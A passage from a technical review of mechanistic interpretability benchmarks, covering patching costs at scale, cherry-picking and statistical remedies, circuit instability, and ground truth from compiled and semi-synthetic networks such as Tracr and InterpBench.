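Llama has 46 times as many pairs as GPT-2 small, and each run takes about 65 times as much compute, which together give the factor of 3,000. Spreading the runs over many machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total compute.

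These figures are also optimistic, because heads and MLP layers are coarse units. Lieberum and colleagues point out that treating a whole MLP layer as one component doesn't show which neurons are active. Llama-3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs.

Many researchers search for important connections between a model's components rather than for important components. The number of parameters is an imperfect guide to the size of this search. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports 1,592,881 connections in Llama-3-8B but 2,235,025 in GPT-2 XL, which has less than a fifth of the parameters but more attention heads.

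### Replacing runs with a gradient

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effect of each swap. Let a be a component's value on the original sentence, a′ its value on the second sentence, and m the score of interest, such as the gap between "Mary" and "John". The estimate is

change in m ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which m changes as a changes slightly. The method has three steps:

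1. Run the model on the original sentence and record every component's value.
2. Do the same with the second sentence.
3. Work backwards through the original run, as in training, to get the gradient for every component at once.

This takes the same number of passes whether the model has 156 components or a million. Exact patching would take 1,056 runs to test each head and MLP layer in Llama-3.1 8B once.

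The estimate treats the score as if it changed linearly between the two values, but many functions in a network are nonlinear. Suppose that m depends on a through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and that the swap changes a from 6 to −6. The score falls from 0.998 to 0.002, so the component matters a great deal. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a gradient of about 0.0025. Multiplying this by −12 gives an estimated change of only −0.03, so the method would wrongly discard the component.

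A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two values. In the example, five evenly spaced points give an estimate of −1.00, close to the true change of −0.995. Mueller and colleagues also used five steps. Stepping from one input to the other takes about five times as many passes. If the steps instead go between the two sets of internal values, one layer at a time, the number of passes also grows with the number of layers, so a 32-layer model needs about 160.

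With this remedy, searching larger models takes a manageable amount of time. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit analysis, reports that one search took 86 seconds on GPT-2 small, using 256 examples, and 366 seconds on Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion parameters. Phi-2 is roughly 23 times larger, but its search took only about four times as long, although the two timings come from different tasks.

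Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of exact patching, loses more accuracy on some models than on others. *PAHQ* (2025) compares plain attribution patching with a faster version of exact patching on GPT-2 medium, measuring how far each resulting circuit's predictions differ from the full model's. The difference was 3.20 for attribution patching and 0.85 for the faster exact patching, where 0 would mean identical predictions. This comparison comes from a paper promoting the faster exact patching. In Mueller and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, by contrast, plain attribution patching did nearly as well as exact patching.

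Even exact patching can miss important components because, like the estimate, it changes them one at a time. Mueller and colleagues found that it did much worse than integrated gradients on Qwen-2.5 0.5B, but they had to use fewer examples for it because it takes so long to run, which may also have hurt its results.

Approximation errors can make a large model look more complicated than it is. *Query Circuits* describes a search for the connections that Llama-3-8B uses to answer individual questions. Ranking connections by integrated gradients suggested that more than 300,000 of them, about a fifth of the total, were needed to reproduce the model's answers to a certain standard. Another search method met that standard with 5,000 on average. Tigges and colleagues also ranked connections by integrated gradients, so approximation errors could account for some of the growth they found in larger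 models' circuits.

### How large are the models in current benchmarks?

Some benchmark designers already consider compute when they choose models. Zhong and colleagues chose Gemma-2 2B because it allowed fast experiments and worked with existing tools. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) announced a contest on mathematical reasoning. It has a separate track for models below 10 billion parameters, so that teams can use methods that take a lot of compute to train.

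| Benchmark | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's AlgZoo | Tiny networks trained on one task each | 8 to 1,408 |
| Mueller and colleagues' MIB | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 117 million to 8 billion |
| Zhong and colleagues' Pando | Gemma-2 | 2 billion |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench | Qwen 3, Llama 3.3 | 14 billion and 70 billion |
| Štefánik and colleagues' challenge | Leading entries in a mathematics contest | One track below 10 billion, one with no stated limit |

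Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading commercial models, and outside researchers cannot examine the internals of closed ones. Open models give some idea of how much larger leading models are than those used in benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, over 80 times as many as the largest model in MIB and nearly 10 times as many as the largest in AuditBench. But it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, which it sends to a few specialised parts of the network. By that measure it is smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, which uses all its parameters for every token. A benchmark therefore needs to report the number of components and the parameters used per token as well as total size.

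### A ladder of sizes

Benchmarks would do better to use the same task and scoring at several model sizes, and report results at each, than to set a minimum size. A minimum of, say, 8 billion parameters would soon be out of date, and it would hide the most useful information, which is how a method's results change as models grow.

Most of the models in the ladder should come from one family, so that differences in training and design are not mistaken for effects of size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies one task in five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. MIB covers a wider range of sizes, but its four models come from four developers. Their accuracy on the indirect object task does not rise with size: GPT-2 small gets 92%, Qwen-2.5 0.5B 99%, Gemma-2 2B 82% and Llama-3.1 8B 69%. If a method did worse on Llama than on Qwen, nobody could tell whether size was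 the reason. Adding a second family with a different attention design would then test claims like Venkatesh's.

Each model also has to be able to do the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the four larger models were right at least 92.9% of the time, but the smallest was right only 30% to 67% of the time, so the study kept it as a boundary case and qualified the results. Measured accuracy also depends on the details of the test. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that GPT-2 small preferred the correct name only 57% of the time, far below other published figures. A benchmark should therefore report each model's accuracy on the benchmark's exact prompts.

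Benchmark reports should also include missing results. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching of connections for the indirect object task on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, but left the entries for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B blank because the method was too slow. Those blanks show roughly where the method becomes impractical. Listing the computing time beside each score would show how quickly other methods approach the same limit as models grow.

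The size of the largest model in a benchmark should depend on the behaviour under study. A few hundred million parameters may be enough for identifying indirect objects, but a benchmark for multiple-choice answering that used Chinchilla models only up to 7 billion parameters would have missed the mechanism. Any claim that a method works on models larger than those tested is a forecast. Benchmark designers can check such forecasts by holding back the largest model, asking contestants to predict their method's score on it from the smaller ones, and then running the test.

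## Who should choose the tasks, and how is cherry-picking prevented?

Holding back the largest model stops contestants from choosing the model size that suits their method, but they can still make many other choices. Cherry-picking means making such choices because they give good results, and reporting only those results. Researchers can do this unintentionally by adjusting a study until it works and then stopping.

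### Where selection enters

The choice of task can decide a study's conclusion. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several versions of each of four tasks and checked whether a circuit found on one version also worked on another. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, circuits worked in both directions for all 9 pairs of versions. When the task was to identify an indirect object, circuits worked in both directions for only 3 of 21 pairs. A team that had studied only repeated sequences could have reported that circuits transfer well between versions of a task.

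The choice of model can matter just as much. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the signals that make attention heads attend where they do, and had a language model describe each one. They counted a signal as interpretable if the description fitted the text that triggered the signal better than it fitted random text. 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

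Researchers choose which components of a model to show. Casper gives the example of a well-known 2017 article on feature visualisation, the technique of generating images that strongly activate a neuron. The pictures on its cover are much clearer than those he found by browsing a deep layer of another image network.

Prompts can be cherry-picked too. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that the indirect object circuit's output often differed most from GPT-2 small's when the gift was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. The dataset had only eight possible gifts, and leaving out those two would probably have made the circuit look better.

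Researchers testing a circuit also have to choose whether to keep only the connections that the search selected, or every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the looser rule raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Researchers must also decide how to switch off the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six decisions this involves, such as whether to replace a value with zero, an average, random noise or its value on another input. The options they list give 384 combinations, though not all of these make sense. No two of the seven published studies they compared had used the same combination.

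Finally, researchers choose which run to report, and a single run can mislead readers even if nobody picked it on purpose. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* includes a control that disables randomly chosen heads. For Pythia 1B, it first reported a single random draw, which gave a value of 36%. Eight further draws averaged 8%, and the original was the highest of the nine.

### Casper's argument and the reply

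Casper argues that a field that accepts cherry-picked results will come to favour methods that do well in the best case rather than the average or worst case. Suppose method A explains one task in ten almost perfectly and fails on the rest, while method B gives a rough but useful explanation of nine in ten. If every paper presents its best example, A looks better and attracts the follow-up work. But someone auditing a model for dangerous behaviour cannot choose which behaviour the model has, so they would find B much more useful.

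The usual reply is that an early science has to start where progress is possible. Casper partly agrees. In an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast, he called the field "pre-paradigmatic" and said that engineers often benefit from exploratory work. He wanted a mix of basic and applied research, but thought that safety researchers had put too much of their effort into basic research. He also valued benchmarks because they show sooner whether a field is making progress.

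The reply works for claims that something exists. Nanda and colleagues' network adds by rotation, and that would still be true if they had examined and abandoned fifty other networks. Casper grants that the case studies he criticises make fairly compelling arguments for their mechanisms. But "this method can explain language models" is a claim about how often the method works, and a hand-picked success is very weak evidence for that.

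Casper's argument is also incomplete, because it shows that the incentive is bad but not how much researchers have acted on it. Measuring that would require a record of the tasks they tried and dropped, and no such record seems to exist.

### How much selection can hide

Suppose a method explains one task in ten, and a team tries it on 20 tasks. The probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

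and the team should expect about two. If it publishes only a success, readers can hardly tell this method from one that always works, because the perfect method was only 1.14 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.88) to produce something to publish. A success on one task drawn at random is much better evidence. The perfect method is ten times as likely to produce it.

A random sample also lets readers put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a method fails on a share f of all tasks, its chance of succeeding on all 30 randomly chosen tasks is (1 − f)³⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.095. So even if a method succeeds on all 30, readers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 9.5%.

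| Random tasks, all explained | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With three failures among the 30, the limit rises to about 24%.

These figures assume that the tasks are independent draws, but thirty rewordings of one task are closer to a single draw. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso faced a similar problem when they combined 1,000 sentences with 1,000 replacement sentences to get a million test pairs. Because the pairs overlap, they treated them as only 1,000 independent samples when calculating confidence. The limits also apply only to the population the tasks were drawn from.

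### Illusions from a single dataset

Choosing a dataset can amount to cherry-picking even when researchers consider the choice routine. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages were about events on particular dates, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and cases. Each dataset on its own would have supported a confident but different explanation of the neuron.

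Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers picked neurons at random and had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons with no expected meaning. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

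Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, and the four datasets occupy different regions. The most extreme sentences in any direction will therefore tend to resemble each other, and switching datasets will produce a different cluster. Their remedy was to test every interpretation on several datasets. In response, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a varied collection, so that the top prompts for each neuron come from at least two kinds of text. It concedes that a neuron could still be misinterpreted if it reached its maximum activation in only one kind.

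### One circuit among many

Circuits have a similar problem, because researchers usually publish one circuit per task, and another sample of prompts might have produced a different one. The standard measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. An index of 0.56 means that two circuits of 100 connections each share about 72.

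In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly redrew the prompts from the same dataset and reran the search for circuits. Changing the search settings could alter the result more than redrawing the prompts did. On a task that gives a start year and asks for a later end year, two versions of the same search method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Their overlap was 0.086, which works out to three shared connections, yet their error rates were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19. A team could report either circuit, and readers could not tell from its score that the other existed.

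Some circuit searches depend on details that should not matter. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reruns a search that removes connections one at a time, changing only the order in which it checks the heads within each layer, and gets substantially different circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two search methods on six tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between one method's circuits for two different tasks. Feature dictionaries vary too. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random start recovered 92% of the features in a dictionary of 512, but only 55% in one of 32,768.

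Part of this is a flaw in the tools. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how the search scores connections, and the resulting circuits were at least as stable as before when they redrew the prompts. But the circuits still differed between sentence templates. When they found a circuit for each sentence separately, GPT-2 small's circuits for matching a verb to a singular or plural noun fell into two groups, each covering different templates, with almost no connections in common.

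Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing less disruptive, with an average overlap of 0.80. They averaged over a whole dataset before choosing each circuit, which can blend several mechanisms into one. Rai and colleagues deliberately produced such a blend by searching for a single circuit in a Llama model using a mixture of additions and questions about which object is in which box. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 matches the full model. Circuits found on each task alone scored no better on their own task (0.92 and 0.60), and close to or below zero on the other (−0.17 and 0.12). A high average score therefore does not show that a model uses a single mechanism.

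However, different circuits can share a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits for copying a sequence, found with common or rare words in five Pythia models. The lists of connections differed, but circuits found on rare words worked on common ones and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared across most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that this test could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and the test distinguished them. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern. Redrawing the examples changed many connections, but the adjustments to the model's behaviour calculated from them stayed nearly the same.

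These results are consistent if changing a prompt's words usually preserves the mechanism but changing its sentence form often alters it. Rai and colleagues varied the form and complexity of their prompts as well as the subject matter, and circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of their 136 pairs of versions. One circuit, found on questions about the first object in a list, scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A benchmark should therefore give more weight to whether a circuit works on new forms of the task than to whether its parts match another team's list.

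Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers redraw the prompts at least 100 times and report the average overlap, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. This multiplies the computation by about 100, and their own average is well below 0.8. *Certified Circuits* (2026) shows that high stability is possible, at least in image models. It repeats the search on many random subsets of the data, and its circuits overlap by 0.973 on average across 40 random seeds. But a method that returned the same wrong circuit every time would score a perfect 1, so stability can only supplement a test of correctness.

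### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to prevent cherry-picking is to have outsiders set the tasks, as in Casper's 2023 challenges. But outsiders may also cherry-pick, preferring tasks whose answers they know or tasks they expect a rival's method to fail. It is safer for them to define a population of tasks and sample from it at random.

A large random sample favours automated methods over careful work by hand, because explaining tasks by hand takes a lot of labour. At the rate they worked, the two winners of the 2023 challenges would need 18 working weeks to explain 30 random tasks like theirs. A random sample will also include tasks that the model cannot do. Organisers can remove those by setting a minimum accuracy, provided that they do so before anyone tries to explain the tasks and that they report how many they removed.

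In a preregistered analysis, researchers write down their choices before they see the results. The six decisions that Miller and colleagues list could serve as a template. But a strict plan leaves no room for corrections, and would have required the solvers of the image challenge to keep setting neurons to zero even after they saw that this was a bad choice. A sensible rule would allow such changes but require researchers to label them and also report the original analysis. Preregistration is also hard to enforce on public models, because a team can run the analysis first and register it afterwards.

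Secret test items help prevent cherry-picking. Circuits often fail on new sentence forms, so a benchmark should hold back some templates, and perhaps whole tasks, as well as names and objects. But outsiders cannot check secret items for mistakes. Each published score also reveals a little about the items, so organisers have to keep writing new ones.

Limits on submissions slow this leakage. Suppose a secret test has 100 items and a team submits 20 equally good methods, each of which is right half the time. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, by luck. But a strict limit hurts an honest team whose first entry contains a bug. Organisers can reduce this problem by allowing unlimited attempts on a public set and only two or three on the secret one.

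Reporting every attempt would let readers correct for selection themselves. Franco and colleagues tested all 13,406 signals they had traced in GPT-2 small from 100 randomly chosen prompts. If all of them had been meaningless, an ordinary 5% significance test would still have passed about 670. They used a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among passing signals to 5%. A contest server can log every submission automatically. Outside a contest, nobody can check that a list of attempts is complete, and researchers get little credit for writing up failures.

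### Scoring the bad cases

A benchmark can also report a method's bad cases alongside its average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for three published circuits, using KL divergence, which measures how much the circuit's predictions differ from the full model's (0 means they are identical).

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
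| Function parameters in computer code | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The later-year circuit's worst result is about as bad as the indirect-object circuit's average. Even in its ten worst cases, the later-year circuit's most likely answer matched the model's. The test was harsher than those in the original studies because it took replacement values from sentences that differed in more than the names.

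The worst-case error alone is a poor score, because it tends to grow with the number of prompts tested and may reflect a quirk of the metric. Wu and colleagues describe a sentence on which a circuit's error was 0.27 with 31 connections but rose to around 80 when they added more. Their metric divides by the size of the model's own response, and they found that extreme scores usually come from sentences where this response is close to zero.

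A high percentile is steadier, and a rough limit requires few prompts. After testing 59 random prompts, we can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of prompts are worse than the worst one tested. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a much tighter limit, based on the sample's 96th percentile, needs 1,282 prompts.

### What population could tasks come from?

Random sampling needs a population to sample from, and researchers have not agreed on one. The simplest option is to pick a random position in a random document of ordinary text and ask why the model predicted the next word. This would keep the organisers from choosing convenient examples, but many of the predictions would be trivial, and others would mix grammar, facts and style in a way that is hard to call a task.

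Another source is existing capability tests, whose designers chose questions to grade models without considering whether anyone could explain the answers. Li and Subramani already use science questions from one such test. The format is narrow, though, and most dangerous behaviours do not look like exam questions. A list of failures reported by users and safety testers would be closer to what auditors need, but it would leave out failures that nobody noticed or reported.

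Components are easier to count than tasks, so a benchmark could draw neurons at random, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, and ask contestants what each one does. But this would measure how well a method explains neurons, which may be the wrong units to study.

Wu and colleagues question whether human-defined tasks are the right units. Any task can be phrased in almost unlimited ways, and a model may use different circuits for different phrasings. They suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that use the same circuit. That might suit research on a single model, but it would be circular in a benchmark, because organisers would need a trusted method of finding circuits before they could write a test of such methods.

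Until researchers agree on something better, organisers could list a few hundred behaviours from several of these sources, publish the rules for inclusion, and draw tasks at random from each source. They could report results for each source separately, so that a high score on exam questions does not hide a low one on reported failures. The list would be somewhat arbitrary, and the confidence limits would apply only to the behaviours on it. But critics could see what it leaves out and propose additions before the next draw, which they cannot do when researchers pick their tasks privately.

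## How can the right answer be known in a realistic model?

Designers can choose a benchmark's behaviours at random, but they still have to specify what counts as a correct explanation of each one. Ordinary language models come without ground truth, so the right answers have to come from somewhere else. Every source involves a trade-off, because the more certain designers are about a network's mechanism, the less the network usually resembles the models that safety researchers care about.

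| Source of the right answer | Realism | Certainty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled network: software turns a program into weights | Very low: no training, mostly zero weights | Very high: the mechanism is correct by construction | Low: someone writes a short program |
| Semi-synthetic network: training makes a network follow a known program | Low to moderate: ordinary-looking weights, but tiny models with one task each | High for which parts matter, lower for what happens inside each part | Moderate: usually one to eight hours on one graphics card |
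| Planted behaviour: extra training gives a language model a hidden rule or habit | Fairly high | High for what the model does, low for how it does it | Moderate to high, depending on the model |
| Published human analysis | High: an ordinary model | Uncertain: the analysis may be incomplete or wrong | High: a lot of expert labour |
| Measured behaviour: what the model does when someone runs or alters it | As high as the model tested | High for outputs, none for the mechanism | Low per test, but rises with model size |

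Even well-known human analyses are doubtful as ground truth. Gupta and colleagues found that some parts of GPT-2 small outside the published indirect object identification circuit affect the output more than some parts inside it. Only compiled and semi-synthetic networks have a mechanism specified in advance.

### Compiling a program into weights

A compiler normally translates a program into instructions for a processor. The one that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues describe in *Tracr* (2023) translates it into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to things that a transformer can do. One example, frac_prevs, computes at each position what share of the tokens so far are the letter x:

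1. For each token, set is_x to 1 if the token is "x" and to 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average is_x over the selected positions.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of x so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles this program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program that shows which results feed into which operations.
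2. It lists every value that each operation could produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited. With three positions, for example, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately, using hand-designed blocks. An operation on single tokens, such as is_x, becomes an MLP. An operation that combines positions, such as the averaging, becomes an attention head.
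4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that is_x is ready before the averaging needs it.
5. It reserves separate places for each variable in the list of numbers that the transformer keeps for each token.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

The finished network keeps 14 numbers per token. Twelve describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds the share. Attention comes before the MLP in every layer, so the network starts with an attention block that does nothing and ends with an MLP that does nothing.

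Ordinary training does not produce weights like Tracr's. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of a Tracr network's weights and activations are zero, and that it has no superposition. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, which is one of the main reasons trained networks are hard to read. A method could do well on a Tracr network just by listing the nonzero weights, but this would be useless on a trained model.

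Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way, and they call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". The main advantage of compiling is that it takes little compute. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) uses Tracr to produce a large set of programs paired with their weights, then trains a network on these pairs to translate weights back into programs.

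Lindner and colleagues also tried to make their networks more natural by compressing each token's list of numbers into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix to do this and kept all other weights fixed. The training objective was to match the original network's output at every layer as well as its final answers. The frac_prevs network could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse.

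Compression was less faithful to a program that sorts numbers. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's averaged only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The original has a separate slot for each position a number could move to, while the compressed version seems to store the position as a single number. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of the network, even though training had explicitly rewarded the network for matching the original.

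### Training a network to follow the program

For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues instead started from random weights and trained ordinary transformers to carry out programs that Tracr had compiled. Each block in the Tracr network has a counterpart in the same layer of the new one. For frac_prevs, one MLP has to compute is_x and one randomly chosen head has to do the averaging. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, so most heads are not assigned any part of the program.

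The training method builds on interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. It turns activation patching from a test into a training target:

1. Take two inputs, such as "x a c x" and "a x x x".
2. Run the program on the first input, but use the second input's values of is_x, which are 0, 1, 1, 1. The program returns 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4.
3. Run the network on the first input, but replace the output of the MLP assigned to is_x with its output on the second input.
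4. Adjust the weights to bring the network's answer closer to the program's.

This never touches the parts without a job, so they can still interfere. Two spare heads could, for instance, add equal and opposite signals that cancel out. The network would then pass every test on its assigned parts, but replacing either spare head would change its answer. The "strict" version adds a term for this. It replaces a spare part's value with its value on another input and penalises any departure from the correct answer. The full training penalty is

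behaviour error + interchange error + w × strictness error

where the behaviour error comes from running the network normally and w sets how much the strict term counts. Gupta and colleagues set w between 0.4 and 1 for 15 of their 16 main programs, but to 10 for frac_prevs.

Without the strict term, replacing parts outside the circuit often changed the output. With it, replacing either assigned part of the frac_prevs network always changed the answer, while replacing any one spare part changed it at most 9% of the time. In the other 15 networks, the rate for spare parts never exceeded 4%.

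The weights also came much closer to natural ones. Gupta and colleagues drew histograms of the weights in three frac_prevs networks and compared them using KL divergence (0 means identical). The divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for Tracr's network and 0.16 for theirs. A histogram is a weak test, though, because randomly shuffling a network's weights would ruin the network but leave its histogram unchanged.

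Comparing how the networks respond to a circuit search is more informative. Gupta and colleagues ran the same search on all three kinds of network at various settings, disabled the parts it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five programs, the correlation with the ordinary networks' results was 0.80 for the semi-synthetic networks and 0.57 for Tracr's. Networks trained without the strict term looked slightly more natural on both measures, at 0.12 and 0.86. This is expected from the trade-off, but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a conclusion.

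### What the semi-synthetic networks can and cannot settle

A reliable answer key helped show which of two search methods was better. An earlier comparison, based largely on human analyses, had found no clear winner. One method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. The other, subnetwork probing, uses gradients to learn which parts to switch off. On the 16 semi-synthetic networks, ACDC was clearly better at finding the true connections (p ≈ 0.0004).

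But this result may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every interchange test was passed. Small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them, including subnetwork probing. Plain attribution patching did worst of the five methods, although Mueller and colleagues found it nearly as good as exact patching on GPT-2 small. Integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC, so the handicap does not affect every gradient method. When a benchmark's networks have an unusual property like this, its ranking of methods may not hold for ordinary models.

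The known circuits also failed some standard tests. When Gupta and colleagues simultaneously replaced every part of the frac_prevs network outside the circuit with its average value, no answer stayed within 0.05 of the original. About 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a wide margin for numbers between 0 and 1. In networks that choose between categories, accuracy after the same change ranged from 63% to 100%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changing many parts at once puts a network into states that never occurred in training. A benchmark that used this test would have rejected a circuit that its own designers had built in.

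InterpBench's networks are less varied than their number suggests. The benchmark grew from 17 networks to 86, but many of the additions apply a function to each number separately, such as cubing it or adding 1. Tracr can compile such a program into a single lookup table, so a circuit search has very little to find. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) reviewed the earlier tasks and concluded that some did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They considered five of the tasks, including frac_prevs, the most robust.

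### Several known circuits in one MLP layer

Each InterpBench network performs only one task, so its features are too few to overlap. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders for this reason. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to address the lack of overlap with networks in which several known circuits share an MLP layer.

The researchers used four tasks. Two test strings of brackets, one for whether the brackets balance and the other for whether there are more left brackets than right ones. The other two blank out repeated letters. One blanks out any letter that matches the letter just before it, and the other blanks out any letter that has appeared anywhere earlier. The researchers first trained a network on each task alone to check that a transformer could learn the circuit they had designed. They then combined tasks by starting each input with a number that indicates the task and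 using one attention head to read it. The circuits share MLP layers but have separate attention heads.

Combining the tasks made the interchange step awkward. If a swap changes the task number, the network may have to check whether a string of letters has balanced brackets, and the program defines no output for that input. The researchers therefore replaced each invalid token with a random valid one.

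Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed the strict term to replace a random subset of the spare parts at each step, half of them on average. Gupta and colleagues had replaced one spare part at a time, which might let the remaining ones act as backups. They adopted the change for the 69 networks they added later.

The researchers trained and released the networks but ran out of time to check whether any single neuron takes part in more than one task. Tasks that share a layer may not share neurons, because a layer has many neurons and, with so few tasks, each circuit could have its own. Anders and Garriga-Alonso say that overlap would require many more tasks or a narrower network. They also did not train sparse autoencoders on the networks, and they expected the results to be difficult to interpret. If a sparse autoencoder failed to find the expected features, either the tool or the training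 method could be at fault, and it is not obvious how to tell which.

### The right output by another route

As in Casper's number-pair challenge, a network may give the right outputs without following the intended rule. Random strings of brackets, for example, are nearly always unbalanced, so Anders and Garriga-Alonso warn that a network could be about 99% accurate by always answering "unbalanced". They made half of their training strings fail exactly one of the two checks a proper solution needs, so that the network could not skip either one. Planted behaviours have a similar weakness, because the extra training usually rewards a behaviour however the model produces it.

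Interchange training is a much stronger safeguard, since it tests intermediate results as well as final answers. But it cannot check anything smaller than the parts it swaps. Gupta and colleagues swapped whole heads and whole MLPs. A head decides both where to attend and what information to copy from there, and their training doesn't determine which of these the circuit relies on. In their indirect object network, each step of the circuit corresponds to an entire layer. The answer key is therefore good evidence about which layer handles a step, but not about how the layer does it, so the benchmark cannot grade any finer detail in an explanation.

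### More than one explanation can fit

Suppose that a network is fully open to inspection and researchers can run every test they like on it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual criteria would then leave only one explanation standing. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several logical recipes for this, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The network is so small that they could check every possible circuit. They did this in two ways:

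- **Circuit first.** They ran each possible sub-network by itself and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then listed every consistent way to read the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two recipes for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that behaved exactly like the recipe's intermediate steps when values were swapped. Both recipes fitted perfectly, and there were 159 such matches in all.

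One circuit can have several readings. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts anything above 0.3 as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 0.7. Either reading is acceptable as long as the later neurons can be read to match.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

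In these counts, Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they use different neurons, even if the only difference is a neuron that the circuit could do without. XOR has just four combinations of inputs (plus some noise), so there is little behaviour for an explanation to get wrong. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the counts fell, at least up to four gates. A language model does thousands of things with the same weights, which may considerably reduce the number of explanations that fit. But the counts leave out many of the larger circuits, and language models are vastly bigger than these networks, so the number could also be higher. This evidence doesn't show which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in large models, but say that anyone who believes this has to show why.

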